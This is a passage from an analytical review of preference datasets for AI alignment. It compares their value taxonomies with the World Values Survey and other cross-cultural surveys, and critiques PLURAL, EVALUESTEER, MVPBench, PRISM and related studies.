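The team's prompts cover fewer topics than the dataset's purpose suggests, because the researchers told the model that generated them to avoid subjects including politics, health and human rights. Annotators also wrote their own prompts, and the instructions encouraged them to raise religion, family and politics. But comparing many people's choices requires shared prompts, and those largely leave out the subjects on which people's values may differ most.

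The annotators are not fully representative. All of them needed some English, even to judge Hindi or Portuguese responses, because the instructions were in English and the team audited explanations written in English. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Annotators were also generally well educated. The researchers created subsets, with 2,215 people in total, that roughly match each country's targets for age, gender and ethnicity, but not for education or political views.

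Movva and colleagues found that the responses in Community Alignment vary little in style, which makes the dataset less suited to measuring many preferences about tone. Llama also wrote all of the responses, so annotators can choose only from what it generates as "diverse values". When it answered the procrastination prompt in this way, its four responses offered distraction, productivity, self-care and spontaneity. Someone who thinks first of the people waiting for the work would have found no response that mentioned them.

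## Which themes of cross-cultural values surveys are missing from the lists?

Four of the lists described so far have no entry for a person's views on religion, on gender roles and sexuality, or on how much to trust other people. They are the combined criteria of UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, the hand-written part of the Multifaceted Collection, the 90 dimensions of AlignX, and the 21 reasons drawn from Chatbot Arena. Social scientists have asked people about all three themes for decades, so their questionnaires are a useful outside check on the lists.

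### What interviewers ask

The World Values Survey grew out of the European Values Study and began in 1981. The Integrated Values Survey merges data from the two, covering 466 surveys in 118 countries and territories. According to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*, the 2017–2022 round covers 92 countries and regions, with more than 156,000 respondents in 102 surveys, or about 1,500 per survey. The World Values Survey sets an effective sample size of 1,200 per country, or 1,000 in small countries. Interviewers usually visit people at home, and WVS Indonesia, the project's Indonesian branch, says that each sample must represent at least 95% of the country's adults.

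The seventh-wave questionnaire of the World Values Survey has 13 thematic sections, followed by demographics. The longest, with 49 questions, covers trust, confidence in institutions and membership of organisations. Another 45 questions cover social values, including family, work and the roles of men and women. Shorter sections cover religion (12 questions), ethical norms (23), migration (10) and economic values (6), among others.

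Several questions bear directly on the job offer. Respondents say how far they agree that "adult children have the duty to provide long-term care for their parents", that making their parents proud has been one of their main goals, and that work should always come first, even if it means less spare time. A person who agrees strongly with the first statement would probably lean towards the longer answer, and one who agrees with the third towards the brisk one. Some people presumably agree with both, and for them the decision is hard.

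Other questions require respondents to choose among values. From a list of 11 qualities that children might learn at home, respondents pick up to five, so someone who picks obedience and religious faith has at most three picks left for qualities such as independence and imagination. Respondents also choose between freedom and equality, and between freedom and security.

Some items in the questionnaire record people's circumstances or knowledge rather than their values. Interviewers ask whether the family has gone without food in the past year and how often robberies happen nearby. Three questions test knowledge of international organisations, including where the International Monetary Fund has its headquarters. A developer who copied the whole questionnaire into a preference taxonomy would therefore include many items unrelated to what people think is right.

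The European Values Study covers similar topics in seven domains: perceptions of life, environment, work, family, politics and society, religion and morals, and national identity.

### How two dimensions came out of the answers

The Inglehart–Welzel dimensions come from factor analysis. Researchers average each country's answers, then look for questions whose averages rise and fall together. If obedience in children tends to be valued most in the countries where God matters most, one dimension can summarise both questions.

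According to *Exploring the Unknown* (2011), Ronald Inglehart found in 1997 that two dimensions accounted for more than half of the variation between countries on over 20 variables, which ranged from politics and economic life to sexual behaviour. The same two dimensions emerged in a later analysis that used surveys from 1995 to 1998 and added 23 countries, which is good evidence that the first result did not depend on which countries took part. The two dimensions still leave up to half of the variation between countries unexplained.

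Descriptions of the two axes differ, including on where family obligations belong. Zhang and colleagues, in the study behind Community Alignment, put ties between parents and children on the first axis, with traditional values. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) defines that axis by the role of religious doctrine and uses the second to show how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives. The Institute for Futures Studies' *World Values Survey* page groups respect for authority with religion on one axis, and trust with self-realisation on the other. The duty to care for one's parents could thus belong to either axis. In a taxonomy with only these two dimensions, it would be hard to distinguish a devout person who feels little obligation to relatives from a secular person who feels a great deal.

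### Schwartz, Hofstede and GLOBE

Three other surveys have shaped research on culture. They sampled different people and asked different questions, so a list can cover most of the themes in one survey but few of those in another.

Shalom Schwartz used a theory of what individuals and groups need to propose ten basic values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He then asked people in many countries, at first mostly teachers and students, to rate how much several dozen specific values guided their lives. On a statistical map that placed items close together when people tended to rate them similarly, the ten values formed neighbouring regions of a circle. Tradition and conformity were side by side, with self-direction roughly opposite.

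Geert Hofstede used questionnaires that IBM had given its employees in dozens of countries around 1970. The questions were mostly about work, such as how often staff were afraid to disagree with their managers. He derived four dimensions from the country averages: power distance (how far people accept unequal power), individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. Long-term orientation and indulgence came later. Indulgence came from Michael Minkov's analysis of World Values Survey data, so Hofstede's model and that survey are not fully independent. A revised Minkov–Hofstede model, presented in a later World Values Survey webinar, also draws on the survey.

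GLOBE, a research project on leadership, surveyed about 17,000 middle managers in some 60 societies during the 1990s. The managers described how their society is and how it should be. The researchers had planned nine cultural dimensions in advance and used the answers to check that the questions for each dimension got consistent responses. The dimensions include gender egalitarianism and in-group collectivism, which covers loyalty to family.

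The World Values Survey is a better check on which themes divide the public than surveys of IBM employees or middle managers, who are unusual in most countries. It samples adults in general and covers far more than work.

### Ten themes in four lists

The table compares ten themes from the World Values Survey questionnaire with the four lists. "Dimension" means the list can record which way a person leans on at least part of the theme. "Topic" or "keyword" means the list includes a related word but cannot record a view. The Multifaceted Collection column covers the 107 seed preferences that Lee and colleagues wrote by hand.

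| Theme | What interviewers ask, for example | UltraFeedback with HelpSteer2 | Multifaceted Collection | AlignX | Chatbot Arena's 21 categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | How important is God in your life? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Family duty and child-rearing | Must adult children care for their parents? | Absent | Absent | Topic: parenting | Absent |
| Authority | Would greater respect for authority be good or bad? | Absent | Keyword: liberalism | Dimension: need for deference | Absent |
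| Gender roles and sexuality | Should men have more right to scarce jobs? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Nation and migration | Should the government limit foreign workers? | Absent | Keyword: culturally inclusive | Topic: international | Absent |
| Trust | Can you trust most people? | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Work and money | Should work always come first? | Absent | Keyword: achievement-striving | Dimension: saving, investment, achievement | Absent |
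| Environment | Does nature come before economic growth? | Absent | Absent | Keyword: environmental safety | Absent |
| Freedom against security | Which of the two matters more? | Absent | Absent | Dimension: autonomy and physical safety | Absent |
| Political participation | Have you signed a petition? | Absent | Absent | Topic: current events | Absent |

Of the 40 cells, 30 are empty, 7 contain only a topic or keyword, and 3 contain a dimension. All three dimensions are in AlignX.

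Even those three fit loosely. Li and colleagues define the need for deference as obeying or worshipping others and following authority, admiration or rules. That describes a person's own inclinations, while the survey question is about society. Someone who hates taking orders may still think that the young should show more respect. On work and money, AlignX can record whether a person saves well, invests boldly or wants to achieve things, but not whether they think the state should make incomes more equal, which the survey also covers.

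Of the three themes, the choice between freedom and security comes closest to being covered. AlignX includes the need for autonomy and concern for physical safety as separate dimensions, so a user can score high on both. Survey respondents are told that most people value both and must then choose one, so two users with identical AlignX profiles could give opposite answers.

AlignX has no dimension for religious belief or political orientation. The tag "culture" could cover religion, but it could equally mean the arts, and an interest in "current events" doesn't indicate a person's politics. AlignX also records whether a user is female or male, but this doesn't indicate their views on gender roles, since people of the same sex disagree about questions such as who should stay at home.

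Some entries share a word with a theme but mean something else. The Chatbot Arena category "environment" covers tone. In the Multifaceted Collection, "trustworthy" describes the answer, while the survey question is about the respondent's trust in strangers, and "authoritative" describes a manner of speaking. AlignX lists "environmental safety" next to physical safety among the needs derived from Maslow, so it probably means safe surroundings. It gets a keyword because a labelling model could also treat it as concern about pollution.

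UltraFeedback's honesty and truthfulness are certainly values, but as criteria for an answer they reveal nothing about how readers think people should live.

Two of the judgements about religion are debatable. The Multifaceted Collection's cell would change to a keyword if the entries that GPT-4 Turbo generated, such as "aware of the complexity of religions", were also counted. "Culture" in AlignX could also count as a topic. Even with both changes, a user's record could not include a preference for advice compatible with their faith.

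AlignX covers Schwartz's ten values considerably better than it covers these survey themes. Autonomy resembles self-direction, dominance resembles power, and deference resembles conformity. Nurturance is close to benevolence and play to hedonism, and AlignX also has entries for achievement and safety. Stimulation is arguable, since openness covers some of it. AlignX clearly lacks tradition and universalism, which is concern for all people and for nature. The closer match with Schwartz makes sense because he and the psychologists whose work AlignX draws on were describing what motivates individuals, while much of the World Values Survey concerns how a society should be run.

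Outside the four lists, *PrefPalette* and DeepPersona both have entries for values, so researchers can evidently include them.

### An audit of three training datasets

A theme missing from a list can still appear in a dataset's conversations. In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) looked for values in the text of HH-RLHF, OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons and a set of GPT-4 answers to the Alpaca instructions.

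First they needed categories. The team searched nine journals, mostly in philosophy and ethics, for the phrase "human value". After removing duplicates it screened 2,326 articles and kept 120 that bore on artificial intelligence. The researchers gave each article one main value and grouped the results into seven categories:

- **Information seeking:** getting facts for immediate use
- **Wisdom and knowledge:** learning for deeper understanding
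- **Duty and accountability:** integrity, privacy, obeying the law
- **Civility and tolerance:** courtesy, restraint, cooperation
- **Empathy and helpfulness:** compassion, generosity, kindness
- **Well-being and peace:** health, security, sustainability
- **Justice and human and animal rights:** fairness, autonomy, dignity

Five researchers, whose nationalities included Indian, American, Nigerian and Pakistani, then labelled 6,501 texts from HH-RLHF by dominant value. Their agreement on a shared set of 200 texts was high, at 0.85 out of a possible 1. The team trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on these labels and used it to classify the texts in all three datasets. People checked 500 of its labels and judged 84% of them correct. The model was weakest on empathy and well-being.

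| Dataset | Wisdom and knowledge | Information seeking | Justice and rights | Other four categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT Comparisons | 78.17% | 5.67% | 0.04% | 16.12% |
| Alpaca with GPT-4 | 66.56% | 26.45% | 0.17% | 6.82% |
| HH-RLHF, chosen responses | 33.84% | 31.71% | 1.76% | 32.69% |
| HH-RLHF, rejected responses | 33.71% | 31.82% | 1.76% | 32.71% |

The two knowledge categories make up 66% to 93% of each dataset, while justice and rights make up less than 2%. Obi and colleagues conclude that such data contain too little variation on justice for a model to learn the full range of views. This is plausible because a rare value leaves few useful pairs. In WebGPT Comparisons, 0.04% is about eight answers, so few that classifier errors could account for all of them.

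The last two rows, however, show almost no difference in labels between chosen and rejected responses, which raises doubts about what the audit measured. If the labels captured the values that annotators favoured, they should differ between the two, at least in the conversations where workers were judging harm. The labels probably follow the user's request, which both responses share. The team's own examples suggest this, since a question about which branch of the military has the most personnel counts as wisdom and knowledge, and one about losing ten pounds quickly counts as well-being.

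The classifier's settings may have made this worse. It processed at most 128 tokens, roughly the first hundred words, and the chosen and rejected conversations in each HH-RLHF pair are the same until the final response. In longer conversations, the classifier probably never reached that response. For the other two datasets, the researchers analysed only one answer to each question, so they could not compare it with a rejected answer.

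The audit is therefore better evidence of what people in these datasets talk about than of what they prefer. Its results also depend on its categories, and the listed sub-values don't include religious faith, obedience, tradition or duty to one's family, although the description of well-being mentions its spiritual side. A conversation about leaving ageing parents would have to be classified as duty, empathy or well-being. Obi and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are mainly Western and that another taxonomy could produce different results.

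### Do people raise these themes with a chatbot?

One could argue that the gaps in the table are harmless because a preference taxonomy only needs to cover what affects an answer. Surveys ask about life and society, but a person who wants help with a spreadsheet has no reason to mention God. Obi and colleagues defend their own categories in a similar way, arguing that Schwartz's values are too general to translate directly into how an AI system should behave, whereas people use chatbots for information seeking all the time.

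The Chatbot Arena data give this view some support. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* also sorted the Chatbot Arena conversations by topic. Engineering and technology makes up 27.4% of them, and computer science and AI another 9.9%. Philosophy makes up 2.9%, politics 2.3%, and culture and society 1.2%. These last three total about 6%, or some 1,150 conversations.

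These shares are only a rough guide. A request for the dates of Kant's life belongs to philosophy but raises no question of value. The job offer would probably fall under career and personal development, at 2.7%, and questions about divorce or the care of a dying relative might fall under psychology or health, at 3.1% and 3.5%. The sample also includes only single-turn conversations, and people often need several turns to explain a personal problem. Visitors to Chatbot Arena come to compare models, so the site may attract programmers and people who pose puzzles.

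The figure is higher in HH-RLHF, where 32% of the 6,501 texts that Obi and colleagues labelled by hand fell outside the two knowledge categories. But many of those conversations come from workers who were asked to provoke harmful answers, so the share among ordinary users is probably lower.

A small share of conversations can still involve a large share of people. In the Chatbot Arena data, 2.65% of conversations are about careers and personal development. If each conversation had that chance of being about the subject, someone who had 50 conversations would have a 74% chance of raising it at least once. The true figure is probably lower because users differ in their interests, but a theme this common could well matter to most users at some point.

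The survey behind Community Alignment supports the objection better, because preferences on everyday requests looked much alike across its five countries. Yet people within each country still differed over traditional and self-expressive answers, so values affected their choices even on ordinary requests that weren't about values, such as help with talking to one's mother.

The objection is thus a good reason not to copy survey questions into a taxonomy. Confidence in NATO and the frequency of street robberies will rarely change an answer. Other questions only need rewording. "How important is God in your life?" could become a dimension for whether the user wants advice that treats religious duties as binding. The question about adult children's duty to care for their parents could be used almost unchanged, because people ask for advice on that.

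Another reason researchers sometimes give for leaving values out is that preferences and values are separate goals. *From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023) divides alignment research this way. It defines preferences as generic ones, such as well-organised formats and a friendly style, and values as a measure of what is good, bad and obligatory for humanity as a whole. The division is reasonable, but if preference lists record style and value lists record common principles, neither has room for the convictions on which people disagree. For example, the belief that children should live near their parents isn't a matter of format, and not everyone shares it.

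### What the surveys leave out

Values surveys also leave people out. The World Values Survey covers adults in private households, which excludes people in prisons, care homes and barracks. Survey teams may also leave out regions with less than 1–3% of a country's population for practical reasons. A small region can be home to a distinct people or faith, so excluding it can remove some of the variation most useful to a pluralistic dataset.

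The questions have their own cultural slant. Interviewers replace "churches" with "mosques" or "temples" where appropriate, but they ask everyone how important God is, which suits Christians and Muslims better than people whose religion centres on ancestors or on practice. Respondents who care about both ritual and kindness must pick one as the basic meaning of religion. Because interviews usually take place face to face in the respondent's home, some people may give the respectable answer on subjects such as casual sex or wife-beating. According to the questionnaire, interviewers' skills can also affect what people say.

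Closed questions also leave out people's circumstances. Someone may agree that adult children should care for their parents and still take a job far away, because a sister lives next door to them or because the salary would pay for a nurse. The survey records only agreement with the principle, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice mainly wants help applying it.

The seventh-wave questionnaire has no question on how people should treat animals, which Obi and colleagues' philosophical categories include. It also doesn't cover response style, such as whether a respondent likes long answers, jokes or technical terms, so it could supplement the existing preference lists but not replace them.

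The themes also change over time, partly for political reasons. The World Values Survey (2025) lists climate change, populism and family planning among the themes of its eighth wave, which began in 2024 and should cover more than 80 countries. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* combines its seven traditional domains with six areas from European Union policy documents, including the rule of law and the welfare state. The standard interpretation of the survey dimensions is not neutral either. The World Values Survey describes the worldwide drift towards secular and self-expression values as "an emancipatory moral progression". A developer who adopted that interpretation along with the dimensions would be treating one end of each axis as more advanced, which many of the survey's respondents would dispute.

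The most serious limit of the best-known dimensions for personalisation is that they describe countries rather than individuals. Suppose that differences between countries make up 20% of the variation in people's answers to a question, and that the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions capture 60% of those differences. A country's position on the two dimensions would then account for only 12% of the variation between people. Hofstede's scores have the same limit because they come from national averages, and answers to two questions can be correlated across countries without being correlated among people within a country.

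The underlying records contain individual answers, so researchers can study variation within a country, but small groups have few respondents. In a national sample of 1,200, a religious minority that makes up 2% of the population would have about 24 members. If half of them agreed that children must care for their parents, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points, too wide to tell whether the minority differs from the rest of the population.

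## What happens when a dataset is built from a values survey?

Somebody has to convert survey answers into choices between two responses before a developer can use them to train a model. *PLURAL*, released in July 2026, does this with answers from the Integrated Values Survey. Each of its preference triplets contains a user's question, a preferred response and a dispreferred response, all written by language models. The conversion brings in themes that most preference taxonomies lack, such as the roles of men and women, but the models also add a good deal that the respondents never said.

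### One answer about strikes

The team drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, which include Iceland and Zimbabwe but no Arab country. Each sample closely matches the national population on sex, age and education, but the team did not match it on religion, region or ethnicity.

One respondent is a woman in her fifties from a mid-sized Brazilian city, with a lower secondary education. Interviewers ask people whether they have joined an unofficial strike, might join one, or never would. The published example doesn't include her answer, but the text written from her answer suggests she would never join one.

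In the first stage, a language model received her demographic details, a group of related survey questions and her answers. It was told to invent a realistic request for advice, one response in line with her answers and one that went against them. In the request it wrote, a factory worker's coworkers are planning an unofficial strike over safety after two accidents in a month, and the worker is afraid of losing their job. The preferred response was to stay out of the strike, and the dispreferred one was to join it.

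These first drafts tended to be terse. In the second stage, a model received the request and one of the two positions, and had to "provide a convincing answer". The advice against striking grew into several paragraphs. It warns that the writer could be fired and unable to support their family, predicts stressful conflict with managers, and recommends reporting the danger through official channels. The opposing response argues that managers can't fire everyone and that the next accident is also a risk.

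Her survey answer supports the advice but none of these reasons. She might refuse to strike because she thinks it wrong, because she distrusts the organisers, or because she has never had a job where the question arose. A model trained on the triplet learns the argument along with the position. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, give an example of people holding the same position for different reasons. They asked more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore to answer questions and rank the values behind their answers. A participant from Singapore and one from China both wanted to hold media companies responsible for misinformation, but the first stressed accuracy and the second stressed public safety and social order.

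Turning a survey question into a scenario can also change what it measures. *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models* (2026) rewrites ten World Values Survey items as dilemmas with two options, because models often give neutral answers to direct survey questions. In its example, a question about the importance of religion becomes a decision about workplace policy. That decision may not show how important religion is to someone, since a devout person may want a secular workplace and an atheist may support time off for prayer.

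*PLURAL* reports a manual check of 50 triplets, in which 98% were faithful to the survey answers and 78% mentioned the respondent's demographic details. But nothing in the strike request identifies the writer as Brazilian, female or over 50. A few triplets contained mistakes, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal.

The models wrote five triplets for each of 41 question groups, which makes 205 per respondent and 410,000 for all 2,000 respondents. The paper reports a total of about 500,000 without explaining the difference.

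### What the conversion leaves out

The survey data contained 59 groups of questions. The team dropped 18 of them and kept only those about prescriptive beliefs, following a distinction by the psychologist Milton Rokeach. Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, such as the belief that children should be obedient. The dropped groups covered descriptive and primitive beliefs. Descriptive beliefs concern how the world is, such as whether elections are fair. Primitive beliefs are convictions about oneself and the universe, such as belief in God. The team also counted personal practices, such as attending religious services, as primitive beliefs.

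Two coders agreed on whether a group was prescriptive for 79.7% of the groups. The team kept the 35 groups that at least one coder had called prescriptive, then added six more after a review.

It drops the rest on the grounds that they don't specify what a model should recommend in a dilemma. This reason is convincing for the fairness of elections but less so for religion. Someone who goes to the mosque every Friday may well want different advice about a job with Friday shifts, and a model would learn more about that from a record of attendance than from most opinions. Some religion remains, because the survey's list of qualities that children should learn includes religious faith. Whether most people can be trusted looks like a descriptive question under these definitions, so trust may be missing here, as it is from the four lists compared earlier. Views on gender are clearly present. If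 a respondent said that men have more right to jobs than women, the models wrote a response defending this view.

All the text is in English, whatever language the respondent speaks, because the team wanted to reduce differences in wording unrelated to values. Another published example shows the drawback. It is based on an Indian man over 60 who did not finish primary school. He asks in fluent English whether to give up rice for a crop that needs less water, and the preferred response is a long, polished essay on how adapting can honour his ancestors. A real farmer in his position would probably ask in another language and might want a two-sentence answer.

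The dataset contains little about response style. The second stage makes both responses long, so the data can't show whether people prefer short ones. The models also have instructions to take sides and not sound neutral, so nobody in the dataset prefers to hear both sides before deciding.

### How much of the survey survives

To test whether differences between countries survive the conversion, the team trained a simple classifier to guess a respondent's country. The test used 500 people from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The classifier was right 89.4% of the time using the original survey answers and 78.0% of the time using the generated text. For the generated text, its input was the average difference between the embeddings of each person's preferred and dispreferred responses.

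Most of the information about country thus survives, but some of it may not come from the survey answers. The models were given each respondent's country, so they could have added national stereotypes, which would also help the classifier. Subtracting one response from the other removes such cues only if both responses contain them. The hand check of 50 triplets is better evidence that the content comes from the survey.

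The team also compared how far apart respondents from the same country are before and after the conversion. The two distributions of distances differed by only about 5% of the average distance. This shows that the models did not reduce each country to a single type of person, though the same people may no longer disagree with one another about the same things.

The team also tested whether a model could learn from the data. They trained a separate copy of Llama-3.1-8B for each of the five countries, using direct preference optimization. Each copy answered 900 dilemmas based on the nine cultural dimensions of GLOBE, the survey of managers. GPT-5 Mini scored the answers from 1 to 7, and the team measured the gap between each model's average scores and the country's GLOBE scores. Training reduced this gap by between 15.7% for Japan and 27.7% for India. Telling the model which country the user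 came from, without training, reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not statistically significant. Two Qwen models, tested only on Brazil, improved by 6.0% and 6.7%.

For India, the team also compared its data with triplets written from Persona Hub, the collection of a billion synthetic personas, using the same two stages:

| Training data for India | Average error, in points | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
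| None | 1.304 | – |
| Persona Hub, about 5,000 triplets | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| *PLURAL*, 5,000 triplets | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| *PLURAL*, all triplets for India | 0.943 | 27.7% |

At equal dataset size, the survey answers produced more than twice the improvement that the invented personas did, which suggests that the answers add information the personas lack. The comparison may somewhat overstate the difference, because the team selected every persona that contained the string "india", which would also match people from Indiana.

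The gains are weaker evidence than they seem that the models learned about particular countries. The GLOBE profiles of the five countries differ from one another by an average of 0.494 points, but the five trained models differ by only 0.089, or 18% as much. If another country's model differs from India's by about 0.089, its error for India is at most about 1.03, still well below the original 1.30. Training on almost any of the five countries would then have produced most of the improvement for India.

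The loss of variation seems to come at least partly from the training method. When the team instead trained the models to imitate the preferred responses, the models retained up to 30% of the variation between countries. Other work points to the same problem. *Aligned but Flattened* (2026) reports a trade-off between cultural alignment and diversity in models trained on World Values Survey answers, and *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that such training erases differences between cultures. *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025) found that training on the survey alone can also interfere with a model's factual knowledge, and that adding stories about everyday situations made the models for different cultures more distinct. This supports turning survey answers into scenarios. The *PLURAL* team saw no loss of knowledge in its Brazilian model, which scored 63.2% on a general examination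 before training and 63.7% after.

Averaged over the five countries, training brought the models closer to the GLOBE scores on seven of the nine dimensions, but it made them less accurate on humane orientation and made little difference on gender egalitarianism. The team suggests that safety training may discourage less egalitarian answers. If so, adding a theme to a dataset is not enough to change a model's answers about it.

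### Typical of the country, or wanted by the person?

The team also asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to compare pairs of responses. For the 104 people who compared the trained model with the original Llama model, the estimated probability of choosing the trained model was 66%. It was 72% in India, 71% in Japan and 58% in Brazil, where the result could be chance. The other 72 people, in India and Brazil, compared the trained model with one trained on Zhang and colleagues' Community Alignment data, and the probability was 57%, again not clearly different from an even split. The team used only the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the preference would probably be weaker on ordinary questions.

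The evaluators judged which response was more typical of values in their country, not which one they would want. In one dilemma, someone must decide whether to compete with coworkers for a senior post. A Japanese evaluator could mark the response that protects workplace harmony as typical of Japan and still want to be told to apply. One evaluator wrote that Japan stresses harmony but that they personally care more about individual expression.

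The team also asked evaluators which response fitted their own values, but it reports only their answers about the country. It argues that so few people can't represent a population, but that each may know what is typical of it. This is reasonable, since 53 of the 68 Indian evaluators were men and 52 were under 30. However, the survey asked the people whose values the dataset is meant to represent about their own views, so the reported evaluation results are based on a different question from the survey data.

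In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) asked 200 people from five countries what they would do, and what would be socially appropriate, when a local custom conflicts with a personal wish, such as keeping one's shoes on in a host's home. In Brazil and India, people were more willing to break with custom themselves than they thought appropriate, while in the United States and South Africa they were less willing. The gap between the two answers was modest overall. A bigger problem for the *PLURAL* evaluation is that participants agreed with one another least when they judged situations in their own country. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model can reproduce a country's supposed norm and overlook substantial disagreement among its people, and a question about typical values is poorly suited to detecting this.

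Language models may also lean towards the norm when they write on a person's behalf. Yao and colleagues asked participants for their own values and those they thought their community held. In nearly all the cultures, the profiles that models simulated were closer to the values participants attributed to their community. *PLURAL*'s models had real survey answers to use, which should reduce this tendency, but they still had to fill in everything the answers left open.

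### From general values to particular advice

Anyone who converts a survey this way assumes that a person's answers predict which advice they would prefer. The study in the four Asian countries can be used to test this assumption. Participants filled in a questionnaire on Schwartz's ten basic values, then chose realistic questions that mattered in their culture and ranked the values that guided their answers. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a participant would rank higher only about 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

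Participants' priorities also changed with the subject. They gave conformity more weight than self-direction on law, rights and social justice (0.201 to 0.153), but gave self-direction more weight on personal life choices (0.361 to 0.115). Someone who values conformity in general might therefore still prefer advice that favors self-direction on a personal choice, such as whether to take a job.

The 53% probably understates what a survey can do for a preference dataset. A language model translated each participant's ranked values into Schwartz's ten categories, and its errors would push the result towards 50%. Those categories are also very general. A question about joining strikes is much closer to the factory dilemma than one about the importance of security, and the *PLURAL* models were given several related answers at once. But nobody asked the survey respondents whether they would choose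 the responses labelled as their preferences, so the accuracy of those labels is unknown.

Ordinary preference data, by contrast, barely record people's values. Yao and colleagues used a language model to classify the reasons that PRISM participants gave for their choices in conversations about values or controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the response's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness and 29.5% factual accuracy. Even when the two responses differed most in their values, 10.4% of explanations mentioned such agreement. A dataset written from survey answers can isolate values, but these figures suggest that its labels oversimplify people's preferences, because someone may prefer a useful answer to one that shares their values.

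### Values against style

For EVALUESTEER, their test of values against style, Ghate and colleagues selected 18 World Values Survey respondents with different combinations of traditional or secular values and survival or self-expression values, such as one who was religious and materialist. They paired each respondent with 16 invented sets of style preferences, one for every combination of length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth, to make 288 user profiles. Because every set of values appears with every style, the researchers can separate the effects of the two, but they can't use the data to learn how values and style preferences are related, such as whether religious people tend to like warmer answers.

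The benchmark's content is narrower than its number of profiles suggests. The team matched 24 survey statements to prompts from PRISM, and GPT-4o wrote two responses to each prompt, one closer to the statement than the other. It then rewrote them in contrasting styles. Four kinds of style and six ways of pairing the responses give 576 pairs across the 24 statements. Judging each pair for 288 profiles gives the benchmark's 165,888 comparisons. The survey questions it draws on do include the importance of God, the acceptability of homosexuality and trust in other people, which touch on all three themes that the four lists omit.

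The six models were four general language models used as judges and two trained reward models. Even the best model chose the right response no more than about 75% of the time with a full profile, but accuracy was above 99% with only the relevant parts. The second figure is high partly because the team kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 was always right when it had the relevant information. Still, the gap shows that a model can be given a user's values and fail to use the ones that matter. Information about values helped the language-model judges more than information about style did, while the trained reward models did better on style. Asking GPT-4.1 Mini to reason step by step improved its accuracy by five to six points when the profile included values.

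When given no user profile, the models favoured responses that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority. The models differed more from one another on abortion, homosexuality and trust. Most also favoured long, cold and difficult answers, although Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured short ones. A user with traditional values who likes brief, friendly replies would have to overcome both tendencies.

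When values and style conflicted, the models on average chose style about twice as often as values, a margin of about 33 points. For Skywork-Qwen, one of the trained reward models, the margin was 46.6 points, or about 73% to 27%.

Part of this may come from how the team wrote the responses, since the style differences are hard to miss while the value differences can be slight. Long responses average 218 words and short ones 49, and the difficult versions have a reading level about 11 school grades above the easy ones. On abortion, for example, the response that counts as mismatched may simply be more neutral. A fairer comparison would need value and style differences that people find equally noticeable.

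It's also unclear whether choosing style is a mistake. When the instructions gave no priority, the benchmark counted the response that matched the user's values as correct. Many people would probably accept that rule for a question about abortion or leaving their parents. But a response that matches someone's values is of little benefit if it's written at postgraduate level and they can't follow it. The users in the benchmark are also invented, so they can't say which response they would prefer.

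### A benchmark with a different meaning of "value"

Liang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) also promise data on diverse human values in *MVPBench*, which has 24,020 examples based on 1,500 PRISM participants from 75 countries. Its seven "value dimensions" are creativity, fluency, factuality, diversity, safety, personalization and helpfulness. These are qualities of an answer, much like those in HelpSteer, and none covers a person's views on religion, family or authority. The participants' profiles do include details such as age, education and marital status. GPT-4o wrote the questions and two responses to each, one that fits the participant's stated preferences and one designed to contradict them.

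Such pairs are easy to learn. Training raised a small Llama model's score from 44.08% to 99.60% on a measure of whether it favoured the matching response more strongly than a reference model did. But when the trained model wrote its own answers, only 26.60% were close in meaning to the preferred ones. On a separate set of preferences, its score rose only from 50.47% to 54.90%.

The results by country are even less reliable. GPT-4o satisfied users' preferences 100% of the time for Vietnam, 5.6% for Brazil and 0% for Honduras. *PLURAL* counts only one participant from Brazil in PRISM, so the Brazilian score may reflect GPT-4o's answers to questions written for a single person.

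## What do users ask for that the lists omit?

The PRISM participants whose profiles *MVPBench* reused also described in their own words how they wanted a language model to behave. The lists only partly cover many of these wishes. People disagree about whether a model should take sides, how many limits it should keep and how closely it should resemble a person. Studies of particular groups report further wishes about dialect, the information a system may use and how much it may do on its own initiative.

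### How PRISM and PRISM-X worked

For the original study, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries in late 2023 (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024). In an opening survey, participants wrote a few sentences of instructions for an imaginary model, described their own values, and used sliders to show how strongly they agreed that various qualities mattered. Each participant then had about six conversations: two on anything they liked, two on something important to them, and two on something controversial in their community. Up to four models answered each opening message. Participants rated every answer from "Terrible" to "Perfect" and continued with the model they had rated highest. The dataset links each of its 68,371 ratings to the person who gave it.

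The researchers told the models to answer in 50 words or fewer so that length would not decide the ratings. The ratings therefore contain little evidence about who likes long answers. The sample is also less global than one might assume from the number of countries, since 42% of participants were born in the United States or Britain.

On the sliders, participants largely agreed that factuality, fluency and helpfulness mattered, with averages of 86 to 89 out of 100. They disagreed about whether a model should reflect their own values or culture, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. A profile that records someone's values therefore doesn't show whether that person wants a model's answers to reflect them.

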